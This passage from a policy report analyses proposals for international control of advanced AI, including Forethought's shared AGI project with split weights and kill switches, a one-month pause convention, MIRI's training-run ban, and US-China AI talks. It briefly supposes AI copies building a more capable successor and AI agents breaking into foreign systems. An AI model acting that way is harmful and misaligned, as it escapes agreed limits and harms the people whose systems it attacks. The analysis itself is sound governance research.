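The senior review also seems to have been used rarely. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported a statement suggesting that no programme had yet needed to go through it, either because none met the conditions or because those that did had received waivers. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

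The 2023 text may no longer be the latest. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also change to cover the whole chain of systems involved in an attack.

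Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, concerned that a rapid update could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to use their own judgement. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill by two other Democratic senators, would put requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into law, so the department could not remove those requirements by itself.

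### Nine founding countries and two votes

Other countries could have a formal say if they helped to build the AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes one such project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, an organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s.

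The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would agree to stop frontier training elsewhere. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. The project would reserve another 10 per cent for countries in good standing, meaning those that have verifiably neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

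Members would have votes in proportion to their shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model would be a major decision, which would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine).

The following table assumes that governments hold all the shares, that every share carries a vote, and that the other eight founders split their 15 per cent equally.

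| Who votes yes | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | Blocked |
| The United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Blocked |
| All nine founders and nobody else | 67% | 9 | Approved |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Blocked |
| Everyone except four of the smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 | Blocked |

The United States can block any deployment but cannot approve one alone. Any four founders can also block one, even if together they hold only 7.5 per cent of the votes.

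These results depend on who owns the shares, because companies and individuals would get no votes. If they bought the entire 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 per cent of shares that carry votes, giving it 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. It would reach two-thirds once 22 per cent of the shares carried no votes, since 52 is two-thirds of 78.

The United States could have this advantage from the first day, because the project would sell the 23 per cent in stages and unsold shares presumably could not vote. If countries outside the project also could not vote with their reserved 10 per cent, the American share would be 52 ÷ 67, or about 78 per cent. The requirement that six founders agree would then be the only real limit on American power over deployment. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds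 of the votes. Any country negotiating to join should insist on adding the founders' requirement.

The draft treaty also needs a definition of deployment. It lists "when to deploy a model" among the major decisions but does not mention how many copies may run. The founders might approve a trial on 5,000 chips, and the United States could then argue that expanding it to 150,000 was an ordinary decision. Each large increase should require a new vote as a major decision.

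The treaty would also leave out some private AI development. A company in a member country would need the project's approval only to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. The invented developer in the earlier examples used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could train its model and run 300,000 copies without any foreign government having a say.

The American government would give up the right to act alone, so it would need good reasons to join. MacAskill suggests that joining would let it share the costs and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also press it to join, for instance by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He thinks these threats would be more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close.

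MacAskill tentatively favours such a project but worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. It would be the kind of centralised project that Forethought's study of coups warned against, though with foreign vetoes as a safeguard. He also concedes that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

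### Split weights and shared kill switches

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, which might take over those data centres after losing a vote. Forethought's plan includes two safeguards against this. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding country a part, so that at least six must agree before anyone can unlock the weights. The data centres would also have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use.

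As with any split key, this protection is strongest before the first use, because an American site that ran the model might keep an unlocked copy. After the first use, the other countries would have to rely more on the kill switches.

MacAskill does not specify how many founders must agree to use a switch. If one is enough, a country outvoted eight to one could shut down the deployment anyway. If six must agree, the United States might disconnect the switches while the founders discussed it. Four seems sensible, because four founders can already block a deployment.

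A switch also has to work on chips in the United States. Suppose the project has 500,000 chips, half of them in the United States, and each chip can run two copies of the model. If the other founders could shut down only their own half, the remaining 250,000 chips could still run 500,000 copies.

### A one-month pause when progress speeds up

In another Forethought note, MacAskill proposes consulting other countries through an international convention, without building AI together. The convention would begin at the start of an "intelligence explosion", when AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

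A panel of leading experts would decide when that point had come. Technical tests, investment figures and economic statistics would guide the panel but not bind it. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month after the panel made that finding and hold the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on matters such as further AI development, new weapons and the protection of democracy once armies no longer need people.

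A single public finding would give politicians a specific event to respond to instead of a gradual change. By then they would also know more about the danger and have better AI to help them assess it. But the United States would probably still make the final decisions, and it could resume development after a month even if every other country objected. The plan therefore provides for review with a fixed waiting period, and other countries' consent would be required only if the new treaties said so.

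Very fast progress would be a problem for this plan. Suppose that AI research has become ten times as fast, the panel takes a month to agree, and the delegates take another month to arrive. By the time the convention opens, the field will have made 20 months of progress at the old pace. Forethought proposes starting the pause as soon as the threshold is crossed, which would avoid the delay while delegates arrive. To avoid the panel's delay as well, the pause could start automatically when a set of tests was met, and the panel could end it early if it found a false alarm. MacAskill thinks an explosion lasting only days or weeks is very unlikely, and expects one that builds up over several months or a few years.

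A narrow American lead would be another problem. Chinese models are seven months behind on average, and four at the closest, so Chinese developers would not catch up during a one-month pause at their present pace. But a Chinese developer could close the average gap in that month if it progressed seven times as fast, or the smallest gap if it progressed four times as fast. It is unlikely to speed up that much without the models that sped up American research. It could steal them, so good security would be especially important during the pause. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but admits that the plan might fail otherwise.

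It is also unclear who would hold the United States to its promise. MacAskill suggests that machine learning researchers could agree to stop work if the government broke it. But their refusal would matter much less if AI were already doing most of the research, as is likely when an intelligence explosion begins.

### Prohibition with exceptions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, wants countries to forbid dangerous development altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training runs above about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller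 runs would be unrestricted. The invented developer's model used about 300 times as much computation as the ban would allow.

They prefer a ban because they think nobody could judge such plans well enough to approve them. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values. The earlier arithmetic about review panels gave a similar result for very large harms and poor tests. The argument is strong for superintelligence, where one mistake might be fatal, but weaker for dangers that testers can measure, such as a model's skill at hacking.

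MIRI's ban would still have exceptions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, would create an international agency with a 15-member council. Ten members together could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, but no veto. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so a majority would require both.

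The draft treaty would also let a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. However, the agency could extend this period as often as it liked, and a country's only remedy would be to appeal. The rule would therefore protect developers if the agency forgot to answer, but not if it wanted to delay them.

The ban mainly covers training and research, not the use of existing models. If the hypothetical developer had finished its model before the agreement took effect, it could probably still run 300,000 copies for customers in a monitored data centre. Its actual plan, to have the copies build a more capable successor, would violate the agreement. But a government could use a very large number of existing models for surveillance without reaching any of the limits, so the agreement would not replace a rule like O'Keefe's.

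Verification would get harder every year. The agreement would require countries to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop below two chips after two years and below one after three. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which they recognise is controversial.

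Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and suggest building up to it in stages. They expect the halt to last until researchers have a several-year record of solving AI alignment problems and broadly agree on methods for superintelligence, which could take decades. Another possible condition for lifting it is a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Someone would then have to decide what that project could deploy, so the agreement would only postpone the question of consent.

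### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, whose agreement MIRI considers essential, first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to SCMP (2026). In September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held the first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

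Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Washington that month. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI.

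The governments left most details of the channel open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which kinds of incident would justify using it, or what information each side would share. In mid-November there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

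A warning channel between the US and China also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger.

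The next exchange was due in November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these practices could improve each country's own reviews, but it would not give either country a right to examine the other's models.

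Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If this is accurate, it is the closest the two countries have come to a shared limit on using AI.

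But the evidence for that agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a much broader principle. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to define a major military action and decide whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds counts as human involvement.

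Neither the United States nor China has agreed to seek the other's consent before deploying AI, or even to give notice of a large deployment. If the hypothetical developer moved its 150,000 chips to AI research, the United States would not have to tell China. China might learn of it through the incident channel, but only if the AI copies later broke into a Chinese system.

Advance notice would be a more realistic next step than consent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, although the agreement gave neither the right to block the other's launch. A similar agreement could cover the largest AI deployments, but it would be harder to verify, because satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, while a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers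 or training the next model.
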